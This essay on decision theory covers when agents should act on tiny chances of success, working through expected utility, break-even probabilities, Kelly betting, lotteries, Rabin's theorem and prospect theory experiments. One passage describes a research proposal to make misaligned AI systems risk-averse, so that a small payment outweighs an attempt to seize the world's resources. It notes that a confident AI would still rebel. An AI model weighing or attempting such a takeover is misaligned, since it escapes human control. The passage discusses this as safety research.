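# Acting on a negligible chance of success: when agents take long shots, and when they should

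## What does it mean to act on a negligible chance?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what will result. An agent is anyone or anything that can weigh options and act on the result, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a government. Some of the hardest choices are between a long shot, which will very probably fail but yields a large gain if it succeeds, and a safe bet, which brings a modest result that is certain or nearly certain.

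In *In defence of fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would spend the money on bednets and prevent one death from malaria. Real charities can't guarantee this, but Wilkinson assumes it to keep the case simple. The other would fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, happy minds might one day run on positronium for ever. There is a tiny chance that this will happen only if the donor funds the research. Wilkinson lets that chance fall as low as 1 in 10^100, where 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Should the donor fund the research and let someone die of malaria?

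Most people at first think an agent should not act on a negligible chance of success, and Wilkinson admits to sharing that intuition. Whether it is right depends on how an agent should weigh the chance of success against the value of the prize.

An outcome here is one way things may turn out, described fully enough to include everything that matters to the choice. The same act can lead to different outcomes because the result also depends on facts outside the agent's control, such as the structure of the universe. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely an outcome is if the agent takes a given act. Theorists disagree about what the number measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, it may be the agent's own confidence, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. The three agree for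 a fair coin but may differ for positronium research, where it is hard to see how anyone would get an objective figure. In more familiar ventures, an agent can at least start from a base rate, the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded.

### Expected value and expected utility

The oldest rule for combining chances with prizes goes back to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about how gamblers should split the pot when a game ends early. Pascal's answer, as Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, recounts, was to give each player the monetary expectation of his stake. The general version is expected value. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

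EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a health agency can either save 100 people for certain or fund a programme that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving two million people and otherwise saves no one. The certain option has an expected value of 100 lives. The long shot has an expected value of 2,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 200 lives. An agency that maximises expected value takes the long shot, knowing there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the 100 people will die and no one will be saved.

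That agency is risk-neutral about lives, meaning that it counts each extra life saved as much as the one before. A risk-averse agency gives each extra life less weight the more it has already saved. It might, for instance, rank its options by the average square root of the number of lives saved. The safe bet then scores 10. The square root of two million is about 1,414, so the long shot scores about 0.14, and the agency takes the safe bet. At those odds, it would choose the long shot only if success would save more than ten billion lives, which is more than the world's population.

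The square roots in this example are utilities, and their probability-weighted sum is the option's expected utility. On Wilkinson's account, utility can be any function of value that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, so it need not be proportional to lives, money or any other measure of value. Maximising expected value is the special case in which utility is proportional to value. Both agencies would rather save 200 people than 100, and 100 rather than none. They disagree only about gambles, and most about those that offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

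Few people find risk aversion about money odd. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not. The gamble has an expected value of 10,000 ducats for either man, but an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. It is much less clear that this reasoning applies to lives. The thousandth person rescued from a flood does not benefit less because 999 others were rescued first. Expected utility theory permits risk aversion about lives but does not justify it, so anyone who holds that attitude needs a reason other than Bernoulli's, presumably that certainty is valuable in itself or that a large chance of saving nobody is especially bad.

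### What the axioms settle

The choice depends heavily on the utilities, so it matters where they come from. Ranking the outcomes is not enough, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers to stay dry with her hands free, then to stay dry while carrying the umbrella, and least prefers to get wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but the better choice changes because the distances between the utilities are different.

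An agent's preferences over lotteries show how far apart her options are on her scale of preference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Bangkok's place on her scale is set by the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

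The same method works on long shots, with failure at the bottom of the scale and success at the top. If an agent would give up the safe bet for a one in a million chance of success, but not for any smaller chance, the safe bet is one millionth of the way up her scale. One in a million is her break-even probability, the chance of success at which attempting has the same expected utility as taking the safe bet.

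John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if she were maximising the expectation of some utility function whenever her preferences over lotteries meet four axioms. She can compare any two options (completeness). If she likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, she likes A at least as well as C (transitivity). For any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one (continuity). Mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two she prefers (independence).

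The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap around the circle, and end up with what she started with but less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

The four axioms don't determine how strongly an agent should want anything, and the risk-neutral agency and the square-root agency both satisfy them. So the theorem supports maximising expected utility but gives no particular support to maximising expected value, which needs the further claim that utility should rise in proportion to value. People used to defend maximising expected value on the grounds that repeated gambles average out in the long run. Buchak notes that such arguments have fallen out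 of favour and that theorists now argue for the axioms instead. The older argument was always weak for long shots, because someone who took a new one-in-a-million gamble every day would wait, on average, about 2,700 years for the first win.

Continuity implies that if the safe bet is better than failure, then for any given prize there is a chance so small that the agent should take the safe bet instead. But according to fanaticism, however small the chance is, a large enough prize would make it worth any finite sacrifice. Whether fanaticism is true is the central dispute in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026), and the four axioms neither imply it nor rule it out.

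### Three senses of "negligible"

People call a chance negligible for different reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

When people call a chance negligible, they sometimes mean only that its probability is small. A one-in-a-million chance is negligible in this sense, whatever the outcome would be. We can't infer from this whether someone should act on it.

People may also call a chance negligible when it is too small to change a decision. Kadie (2013), in *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a paper on how a reasoning system should draw tentative conclusions, illustrates this with a revolver that holds one bullet in six chambers. Someone spins the cylinder and offers a bet that the gun will not fire. If each side stakes a dollar, the bet is worth taking, since the chance of winning is five sixths and anything above one half would be enough. The chance that the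 gun fires does not change the decision. But if the bettor would win a dollar or lose his life, that same chance makes the bet a terrible one.

Kadie gets this result by treating the loss of a life as infinitely bad, so that no chance short of certainty would be enough. But that assumption would also rule out crossing a road to earn a day's wages, and the example doesn't need it. For a risk-neutral bettor who stands to gain one dollar, the bet has a negative expected value once the possible loss exceeds five dollars.

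The same is true of a long shot, where the small chance is of a gain rather than a loss. To a risk-neutral buyer, a one in a million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so a one-dollar ticket is a bad buy. If the prize is $5 million, the chance is worth five dollars and the same ticket is a bargain. The same probability is therefore negligible at the smaller prize but not at the larger one.

Standard theory allows only this sense. Each probability in the expected utility sum multiplies a utility, so none drops out just because it is small. Small-probability discounting, the policy of treating every chance below some fixed threshold as zero, therefore departs from the theory.

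A chance can be too small to be worth thinking about, because deliberation takes time. Kadie cites Judea Pearl's view that in daily life the effort of considering payoffs outweighs the benefit, and replies that an idealised reasoner computes without effort and so has no excuse for ignoring them. Real agents do have that excuse, and the theory doesn't require them to calculate every time. An encyclopedia article, *Decision Theory*, describes expected utility maximisation as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, which need not themselves involve any calculation. A habit of ignoring remote possibilities can pass that assessment if it mostly leads to the right choices. But nobody can tell whether a chance deserves thought without some idea of what is at stake. Someone who dismisses every one-in-a-million chance unexamined will save a lot of time but miss the rare one whose prize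 is large enough to justify taking it.

An agent also needs to know how much an attempt adds to the chance of success, which can be tiny even when success is likely. Few real choices resemble the donor's case as we naturally picture it, with the good outcome impossible without the donation and barely possible with it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares two cases, which we can illustrate with numbers. In the first, an agent chooses between a sure gain of 1 and a 0.2% chance of 1,000. In the second, the agent already has a 49.9% chance of 1,000 and can either add a sure gain of 1 or raise that chance to 50.1%. No outcome in the second case is improbable, but the attempt still adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of the prize. In both cases, the attempt beats the sure gain by 1 in expected value.

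### What a model implies, what agents should do and what they do

Whether an agent acts on a negligible chance can be a question about a model. Once the model specifies the agent's utilities and probabilities, we can calculate which option has the higher expected utility. The result holds for any agent that fits the model, but other agents can't use it as advice.

It can also be a question about what an agent ought to do, which normative decision theory studies. Consistency is only part of the answer. Buchak distinguishes whether an agent's preferences are consistent from whether they are reasonable. Reasonableness includes whether her confidence fits the evidence and whether she wants things worth wanting. A donor who thinks positronium research has a one in ten chance of success may satisfy every axiom and still be badly wrong about positronium.

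Descriptive decision theory concerns "regularities in the choices that people are disposed to make" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Descriptive Decision Theory*, 2017). Wilkinson cites research in which many respondents judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than an operation with no risk. This finding describes the respondents' judgments, but it does not show that a 1% chance of permanent harm is negligible or that expected utility is the wrong standard for choosing an operation.

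Observed choices can also mislead about what an agent believes. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week, at an expected loss of money, may overrate his chances. He may also know the odds perfectly well and enjoy a week of imagining the win. In that case "lose, after a pleasant week" is a different outcome from "lose", and the ticket may be worth its price to him. Buchak points out that if an observer may redescribe outcomes as finely as he likes, every choice will maximise some expected utility, and no choice will count as a mistake under the theory. Most philosophers therefore accept some limit on redescription. John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The pleasant week probably passes that test, so the man may have bought his ticket without misjudging the odds.

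## How small can the chance be before an attempt stops paying?

An attempt pays if its chance of success is higher than the agent's break-even probability. That depends on three utilities: those of success, of failure and of making no attempt. If the chance of success is p, attempting has an expected utility of

p × u(success) + (1 − p) × u(failure)

The agent breaks even when this equals u(no attempt). Solving for p gives

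p* = [u(no attempt) − u(failure)] / [u(success) − u(failure)]

The numerator is how much worse failure is for the agent than not trying, and the denominator is how much better success is than failure. For the risk-neutral health agency, p* is 100 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. For the agency that ranks options by square roots, it is 10 ÷ 1,414, or about 1 in 141. The programme's 1 in 10,000 chance falls between the two, so only the risk-neutral agency takes it.

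If failing would leave an agent no worse off than not trying, p* is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. This is true of an agent who cares only about reaching a fixed target and will certainly miss it unless she tries. For an agent with something to lose, p* is above zero, and the shape of her utility function determines how far above.

### One gamble under four utility functions

Suppose someone with $100,000 can pay $100 for a chance at $1 billion. If she declines, she keeps $100,000. If she tries and fails, she has $99,900, and if she succeeds she has $1,000,099,900.

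With linear utility, failure costs 100 and the gap between success and failure is a billion, so the break-even chance, p*, is 1 in 10 million. This is the risk-neutral answer, and at that chance the gamble's expected payout equals its price.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, whether it takes her from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Losing $100 lowers her utility by ln(100,000/99,900), or about 0.001. The difference in utility between success and failure is ln(1,000,099,900/99,900), or about 9.21. Dividing the first number by the second gives the smallest chance at which she would take the gamble, about 1 in 9,200. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, she won't pay $100 for the gamble even though its expected payout is $100,000.

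A bounded utility function can make her more cautious again. Take u = 1 − exp(−aw), where w is her wealth and a is 0.00001. Her utility is 0 when she has nothing and approaches 1 as her wealth grows. It is 0.632 at $100,000 and 0.99995 at $1 million, so the other $999 million of the prize adds almost nothing. Failure lowers her utility by about 0.00037 and success raises it by about 0.368, so she breaks even when the chance of success is about 1 in 1,000.

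A convex utility function, on which each extra dollar is worth more than the last, lowers p* instead. If utility is the square of wealth, p* falls to about 1 in 50 billion.

The table gives these results along with two variations, one with a larger stake and one with a larger payout.

| Utility of wealth w | $100 for $1 billion | $50,000 for $1 billion | $100 for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² (convex) | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 133 million | 1 in 50 quadrillion |
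| w (linear) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| ln w (logarithmic) | 1 in 9,200 | 7% | 1 in 16,100 |
| 1 − exp(−0.00001w) (bounded) | 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 1 in 1,000 |

For the two risk-averse functions, the prize matters much less than the stake. Making the payout a thousand times larger cuts the break-even probability by less than half under logarithmic utility and makes no visible difference under the bounded function. But if the stake rises from $100 to half of everything the agent owns, the break-even probability goes from very small to 7% under logarithmic utility and 39% under the bounded function. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, an agent with logarithmic utility should pay $100 but refuse to pay $50,000, even though the expected payout is $1 million.

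Under logarithmic utility, the chance she needs depends on the size of the loss relative to her wealth. Someone with only $1,000 would need a chance of about 1 in 130 before paying $100 for a shot at the billion, while someone with $1 million would accept about 1 in 69,000. Two people with the same attitude to risk and the same beliefs about the odds can therefore both be right when one takes a long shot and the other declines it.

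### The floor that bounded utility sets

With the bounded function, we can find the lowest value that p* could ever take. Call the agent's wealth W, the stake c and the payout G. Failure costs exp(−a(W − c)) − exp(−aW), and the gap between success and failure is exp(−a(W − c)) − exp(−a(W − c + G)). Dividing both by exp(−a(W − c)) leaves

p* = [1 − exp(−ac)] / [1 − exp(−aG)]

As the payout grows, the denominator approaches 1 but never reaches it, so p* falls towards 1 − exp(−ac) but never reaches it. For a $100 stake, that floor is just under 1 in 1,000, and a payout of $1 million brings p* within a hundredth of one per cent of it. A bigger prize would barely lower p* further, so tempting this agent would take a better chance or a lower stake.

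Her wealth does not appear in the formula because the utility function is exponential, which makes a $100 loss matter as much to a millionaire as to a pauper when they consider the same gamble. Other bounded utility functions also imply a minimum chance, but it may change with wealth. In general, the minimum chance is the utility lost by failing divided by the difference between the function's upper bound and the utility after failing.

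The floor also rises with the stake, whereas small-probability discounting uses the same threshold at every price. For small stakes the floor is roughly a times c, so if the gamble cost one cent, the agent would accept a chance as low as about 1 in 10 million. The floor also depends on how quickly utility approaches its ceiling. If a were a thousand times smaller, the floor for a $100 stake would be 1 in a million. So even if we know that an agent's utility is bounded, we can say very little about which long shots she should take until we know where the ceiling starts to matter. That is easier to guess for money, since one person can only buy so much, than for lives, where philosophers dispute whether there should be a ceiling.

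Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research group that studies advanced AI, recommends training AI systems toward this same function. An AI with the wrong goals might try to seize control of the world's resources, and the proposal aims to make a modest payment more attractive to it than the attempt. Suppose a is 0.01, and the AI gives itself a 50% chance of seizing control and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is then enough. This agent values the universe barely more than a few hundred dollars, so the amount it could seize hardly affects the offer needed.

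A 50% chance is not a long shot, but the case shows how a ceiling on utility makes an agent care less about the size of a prize and more about its probability. Forethought concedes that the method would not stop an AI confident enough of success from rebelling, because no payment could be as likely as the takeover. Making the AI more risk-averse could backfire, since it might then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

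### How much to stake

So far the agent could only accept or refuse a gamble at a fixed price. If she can choose her stake, a better question is how much she should bet. The best-known answer comes from John Kelly, a researcher in communication theory.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time. Betting everything on every game maximises the expected value of his capital, but a single wrong message loses him everything, and one is certain to come if he plays for long enough. Kelly advises betting a fixed share of his capital each time, chosen so that the capital grows as fast as possible in the long run, which here means 20%. If the game never ends, then with probability one he will eventually get ahead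 of a gambler who bets any other fixed share, and stay ahead.

The same reasoning works at longer odds. Suppose a bet pays b dollars of profit for each dollar staked and wins with probability p. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his wealth, a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. To maximise long-run growth, he maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth:

p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

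Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = [pb − (1 − p)] / b

KDnuggets' *How to Tackle a Lottery with Mathematics* (2016) gives the rule as the expected net profit divided by the net profit if the bet succeeds.

Suppose a ticket has a one in a million chance of winning and pays 2 million to 1. On average, each dollar staked brings back about two dollars. A risk-neutral agent with $100,000 would therefore stake all of it, with a 999,999 in a million chance of losing it. Under the Kelly rule, she would stake one part in two million, which is 5 cents.

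Her best stake is only 5 cents because a win at that stake pays $100,000 and doubles her wealth. An extra dollar would then add half as much to the logarithm of her wealth as it does now. The ticket returns two dollars on average for each dollar staked, so this halving cancels its advantage, and staking another cent would not raise the expected logarithm of her wealth.

Under this rule, any chance, however small, justifies some stake if the odds are favourable, though the stake shrinks as the chance does. The same holds for any utility function without a kink at the agent's present wealth, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range. But many attempts have a minimum stake. If the ticket costs a dollar, she can't buy 5 cents' worth, and an agent with logarithmic utility would need about $800,000 before buying one ticket was better than buying none.

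In *Parimutuel betting markets*, Ziemba (2020) describes nearly the same game, with a one-dollar ticket and a $2 million prize, and notes that the player will probably go bankrupt before winning, despite the favourable odds. Ziemba also considers a version of the Canadian Lotto 6/49 in which each dollar staked has an expected profit of 18 cents. The Kelly fraction is 0.00000011, so a bettor would need about $9 million to justify buying a single one-dollar ticket. Someone who kept to such small stakes would almost certainly multiply his money eventually, but this would take millions of years on average.

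Kelly's argument relies on the long run, which is extremely long for long shots. An agent who stakes 5 cents in every $100,000 on the one-in-a-million ticket, once a week, has a long-run growth rate that would double her money about every 69,000 years. Kelly writes that he uses logarithms because the gambler reinvests his winnings in repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but forbade him to reinvest, he should put the dollar on whatever had the highest expected value. If the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how he compared being broke with being rich.

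An agent who faces a single long shot can't justify a tiny stake by pointing to long-run growth. She can justify it only if her utility is logarithmic, or something like it, which depends on what she values.

Abrams and Garibaldi (2010), in *Finding good bets in the lottery, and why you shouldn't take them*, reach a similar verdict on real lotteries by a different method. They looked for drawings in which the jackpot had rolled over so often that a ticket was worth more than its price, and found one in the Lotto Texas drawing of 7 April 2007, with an expected return of +30%. The famous jackpots were worse bets. A month earlier, Mega Millions had advertised $390 million, but the expected return was −26%, because the cash value after tax was about $175 million and players had bought 212 million tickets, so a winner could expect to share the prize. Putting the advertised prize into the break-even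 formula therefore gives a p* that is much too low.

To decide whether the Texas ticket was a good investment as well as a good bet, they used mean-variance analysis, a standard method in finance that weighs average return against variability. They compared the ticket with shares, property and bonds for an investor with $1,000, and ignored any holding under 50 cents. They found that the investor should buy no tickets unless she could buy into a syndicate buying about 145,000. A syndicate that size would have about a 1 in 180 chance of the jackpot, which is much better than a single ticket's chance.

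Mean-variance analysis is a questionable tool for long shots because it counts a large win as variability, just as it does a large loss, and nearly all of a lottery ticket's variability comes from the chance of winning. The Kelly rule doesn't have this defect, but it gives no more support for buying the Texas ticket. Under that rule, a bettor would have needed roughly $100 million to justify spending a dollar on it.

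### Insurance and lottery tickets

People buy lottery tickets anyway, usually on much worse terms than these. Ziemba puts the typical expected return of a lottery at 40 to 60 cents on the dollar. Someone with linear utility would refuse such a ticket, and so would someone risk-averse. Convex utility would explain the purchase. If her utility were the square of her wealth, an agent with $100,000 would pay $100 for a chance at a billion dollars even if the expected payout were only two cents. But she would also refuse to insure her house unless the insurer charged less than its expected claims, and many people who buy lottery tickets also buy insurance that costs more than the expected claims.

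Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948 that a single utility function could account for people buying both insurance and lottery tickets if it were convex at some levels of wealth and concave at others. In the version Ziemba gives, utility is convex around the person's present wealth and concave at higher and lower levels.

Suppose a household has $100,000, a fire would cost it $50,000, and losing $50,000 would be 100,000 times as bad as losing $1. If the chance of a fire is 1%, the expected loss is $500, but the household would pay up to about $1,000 for insurance. Suppose also that gaining $1 million would be two million times as good as gaining $1, perhaps because it would change how the family lives. Then a one in a million chance of that gain has an expected value of $1, but the household would pay up to about $2 for it. The household can therefore buy both insurance and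 a lottery ticket without being inconsistent.

For long shots, p* can be lower than the risk-neutral figure when the prize is one size and higher when the prize is larger. A million dollars might change the family's life. A billion would too, but it wouldn't change it a thousand times as much, and the function is concave again at that level.

The function also predicts behaviour that is rarely seen. Someone in the middle of the convex stretch should be eager to stake much of her wealth on a coin toss, even at slightly unfair odds, but few people are. If the stretch covers fixed levels of wealth, a family that inherits enough to pass beyond it should also stop buying lottery tickets. Ziemba recounts that Harry Markowitz proposed a differently shaped function in 1952, which ruled out some of this unobserved behaviour. Markowitz also suggested that people might simply enjoy gambling, and John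 Conlisk later built that idea into a model that fitted actual risk-taking quite well.

*Economics versus psychology* (Schilirò, 2017) treats the 1948 paper as part of how economics separated itself from psychology. That separation is a drawback here because the buyer's motive matters. Enjoying the game, or giving a tiny chance more weight than its probability warrants, would also explain the purchase, but only convex utility would change p* for a long shot that the agent did not enjoy and whose odds they had judged correctly.

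### Caution over small stakes

Concave utility is also a problematic explanation of caution. Many people would turn down a coin toss that would cost them $100 if they lost and pay $110 if they won. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that we get absurd results if we attribute this to risk aversion, draw a concave utility curve to match and use it to work out which long shots they should take.

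Suppose someone would turn down that coin toss at any level of wealth, solely because her utility function is concave. Let one unit be the utility she would lose with the first $100. Since she refuses the toss, gaining $110 must be worth at most one unit. She would also refuse it if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 before it. These limits add up to 11, so no gain, however large, can be worth more than 11 units to her.

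Losses, by contrast, take away more units as they mount. Each of the first two $100 losses takes away at least one unit, each of the next two at least 1.1, and each of the two after that at least 1.21. By the time she has lost $1,000, she has lost at least 12.2 units. So she must refuse any coin toss on which she could lose $1,000, however much she could win.

The result is just as strange for long shots. If she pays $100 for a chance at a fortune, she loses one unit of utility if she fails, and the gap between success and failure is at most 12 units, so her break-even probability is at least 1 in 12. A person who dislikes one mildly favourable coin toss would therefore have to refuse to pay $100 for a 5% chance of a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that, so concave utility can't be what makes people refuse the coin toss.

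The theorem assumes that she would refuse the toss over a wide range of wealth. It doesn't apply to someone who would refuse today but accept if she were a little richer. That seems unlikely to describe most people who refuse, though, because having a few thousand dollars more wouldn't obviously change their minds.

The logarithmic function also avoids this problem, because it makes an agent almost neutral about small stakes. With $100,000, she would accept the coin toss for any prize above about $100.10. The bounded function with a = 0.00001 gives nearly the same figure. Yet both agents refuse to pay $100 for a one in a million chance of a billion dollars, which has an expected payout of $1,000. They refuse because most of the billion is worth so little to them, not because they are anxious about the $100. Rabin's theorem is no objection to that reasoning, but it does mean that we can't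 measure how quickly the value of extra money falls by watching people turn down small bets.

Rabin conjectured that the main cause of such refusals is loss aversion, the tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position and to give losses more weight. Suppose a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, and utility is otherwise linear. She then refuses the coin toss because losing $100 feels like losing $200, which outweighs a gain of $110. But she would accept a toss that might lose her $1,000 if it paid more than $2,000, so the absurdity disappears. For the $100 gamble on a billion dollars, doubling the weight of the loss raises p* from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 5 million, which is still far below 1 in 12.

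James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj have defended expected utility on different grounds. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, they reply that Rabin's result is a problem for theories in which utility depends on total wealth, but does not arise if utility depends on income. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this because they don't specify what an outcome must be. But an agent who evaluates each gamble by the income it would bring, regardless of her existing wealth, is measuring from a reference point, as the loss-averse agent does. She may then choose differently between the same two final amounts of wealth depending on which changes led to them, and it is hard to see why she should if she cares only about wealth.

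## What do people do when the chance is tiny?

A loss-averse agent judges outcomes as gains or losses from where she stands now, but she may still multiply each one by its true probability. Most people don't seem to do this. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, which is usually lower than the probability but tends to be higher when the probability is low. They suggested that overweighting low probabilities might help explain why people like both insurance and gambling, which Friedman and Savage had attributed to a utility function that is convex in places. If Kahneman and Tversky are right, many people take long shots because they give the chance of success more weight than it deserves.

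### The weighting curve

In prospect theory, a gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p) × v(x). Here v(x) is how much the person values the gain and w(p) is the decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The values they found were below 1, which means that small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. They estimated γ separately for each of 25 graduate students, and the median was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

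Each student spent three one-hour sessions at a computer, choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Each gamble was shown with its expected value and seven sure amounts, and a second set of seven then narrowed down the amount at which the student switched. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its expected value, but valued a 90% chance of $200 at only $131, well below its expected value of $180. A 1% chance of losing $200 seemed as bad as losing $3 for certain, although the expected loss was $2. Overweighting small chances in this way can make both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy look like good value.

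The students earned $25 for taking part, whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which paying people according to their choices made little difference.

The formula with γ = 0.61 gives these weights for gains:

| Stated probability | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 18.6% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 |
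| 0.1% | 1.45% | 14.5 |
| One in a million | 0.022% | 219 |

On this curve, a chance of 0.001 counts as about 0.0145. But the last two rows are extrapolations, because the smallest chance the students faced was 1%. Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%.

Extending the curve to very small chances gives results that are hard to believe. Near zero, w(p) is roughly p^0.61, so a chance a thousand times smaller gets a weight less than seventy times smaller. If the agent who can pay $100 for a chance at $1 billion values money linearly, she breaks even at 1 in 10 million using true probabilities, but at about 1 in 300 billion using the weighting curve. At 1 in 300 billion, the expected payout is a third of a cent, and I doubt that anyone would pay $100 for that. Any theory of long shots that uses the curve at such odds relies on a formula that nobody has tested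 there.

The students' answers also hint that people pay little attention to the size of the prize in a long shot. When the prize for a 1% chance doubled from $200 to $400, the median value rose only from $10 to $12, whereas under the fitted formulas it should have doubled too. This is a single comparison among 25 people, but it suggests that the students were partly valuing having any chance at all.

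Tversky and Kahneman knew that their curve was unreliable near zero. They warned, as they had in 1979, that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. Their formula can describe only the overweighting.

### Ignored or exaggerated

Experiments on insurance have found that some people disregard a small chance of loss, while others pay far more than the expected loss to insure against it. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At that probability, the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

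In a second experiment, McClelland and colleagues kept the probability of a loss at 1% but raised the loss to $40, and the bids split in much the same way. This makes it less likely that people who bid nothing in the first experiment did so because they didn't care about an expected loss of 4 cents. The split lasted through 50 rounds, but participants may have learned little from them, since 50 independent draws at 1% have a 60% chance of producing no loss.

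A split like this makes averages misleading. Suppose half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids six times the expected loss. The average bid is three times the expected loss, and a researcher who fitted a weighting curve to it would conclude that people moderately overweight a 1% chance, even though nobody in the group does.

The split also appears when more money is at stake. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment on insurance against large but very unlikely losses. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague instead of exact, fewer people would pay nothing, and the rest would pay more.

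One explanation for the zeros is that people ignore a risk until its probability passes some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) raised this possibility after people in its laboratory studies bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Its other explanation was that utility is convex over losses, so losing twice as much feels less than twice as bad. That would make people reluctant to insure against large losses, but it can't easily explain why others facing the same small risk pay many times the expected loss.

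Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, show how a threshold could arise even if people maximise expected utility. Finding out the probability of a rare event takes effort. If a householder suspects that she has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $200,000, her expected loss is $20 a year, and the afternoon she would spend checking may be worth more to her than that. She may therefore do nothing, even if the insurance is a bargain. An insurer or a regulator could change her mind by making the probability easier to find.

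This is plausible for floods and earthquakes, but it doesn't explain the laboratory results. The people who bid nothing at 1% already knew the probability, so some people apparently dismiss a small chance even when they know exactly how small it is. And vague probabilities, which should make the truth harder to discover, reduced the number of people who paid nothing.

Others may be unable to tell one small chance from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with comparisons such as the risk of dying in a car accident, to see whether they could judge which plants were safer. People needed a good deal of context to do so, in particular comparison scenarios at other points on the probability scale, which could call up their own feelings about risk. The difficulty is one of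 evaluability, the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues' term for how easily someone can judge a quantity with nothing to compare it to.

Treating all tiny chances alike is a serious handicap when judging long shots. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times better than 1 in 10 million, and the difference can easily determine whether an attempt is worth making. Someone who thinks of both as just "tiny" can't compare either with her break-even probability, so she will have to decide on other grounds, such as how vividly she can imagine success.

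### Odds that people read and odds that they experience

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn the odds from experience, and rare events then tend to influence their choices less.

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed in 2004 that people can be less willing to take a long shot when they learn about it by sampling than when they read the odds. Half of their participants read a description of each pair of options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one outcome at a time, before making a single choice that counted. One pair offered a 10% chance of 32 or a sure gain of 3. Among those who read the odds, 48% chose the long shot, compared with 20% of those who sampled.

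The median participant made about 15 draws for each pair of options, which is seven or eight per option. A 10% prize has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Many participants therefore had no reason to think that the button ever paid 32.

The same arithmetic applies to any rare event. The chance that an event with probability p fails to appear in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. If people each make ten draws and estimate the probability of a 5% event from what they saw, about 60% of them (0.95^10) will never see it and will conclude that it never happens. Another 32% will see it once and put its probability at 10%, twice the true value. The remaining 9% will see it more than once and put it higher still. The average estimate is exactly right, even though most people put the probability at zero.

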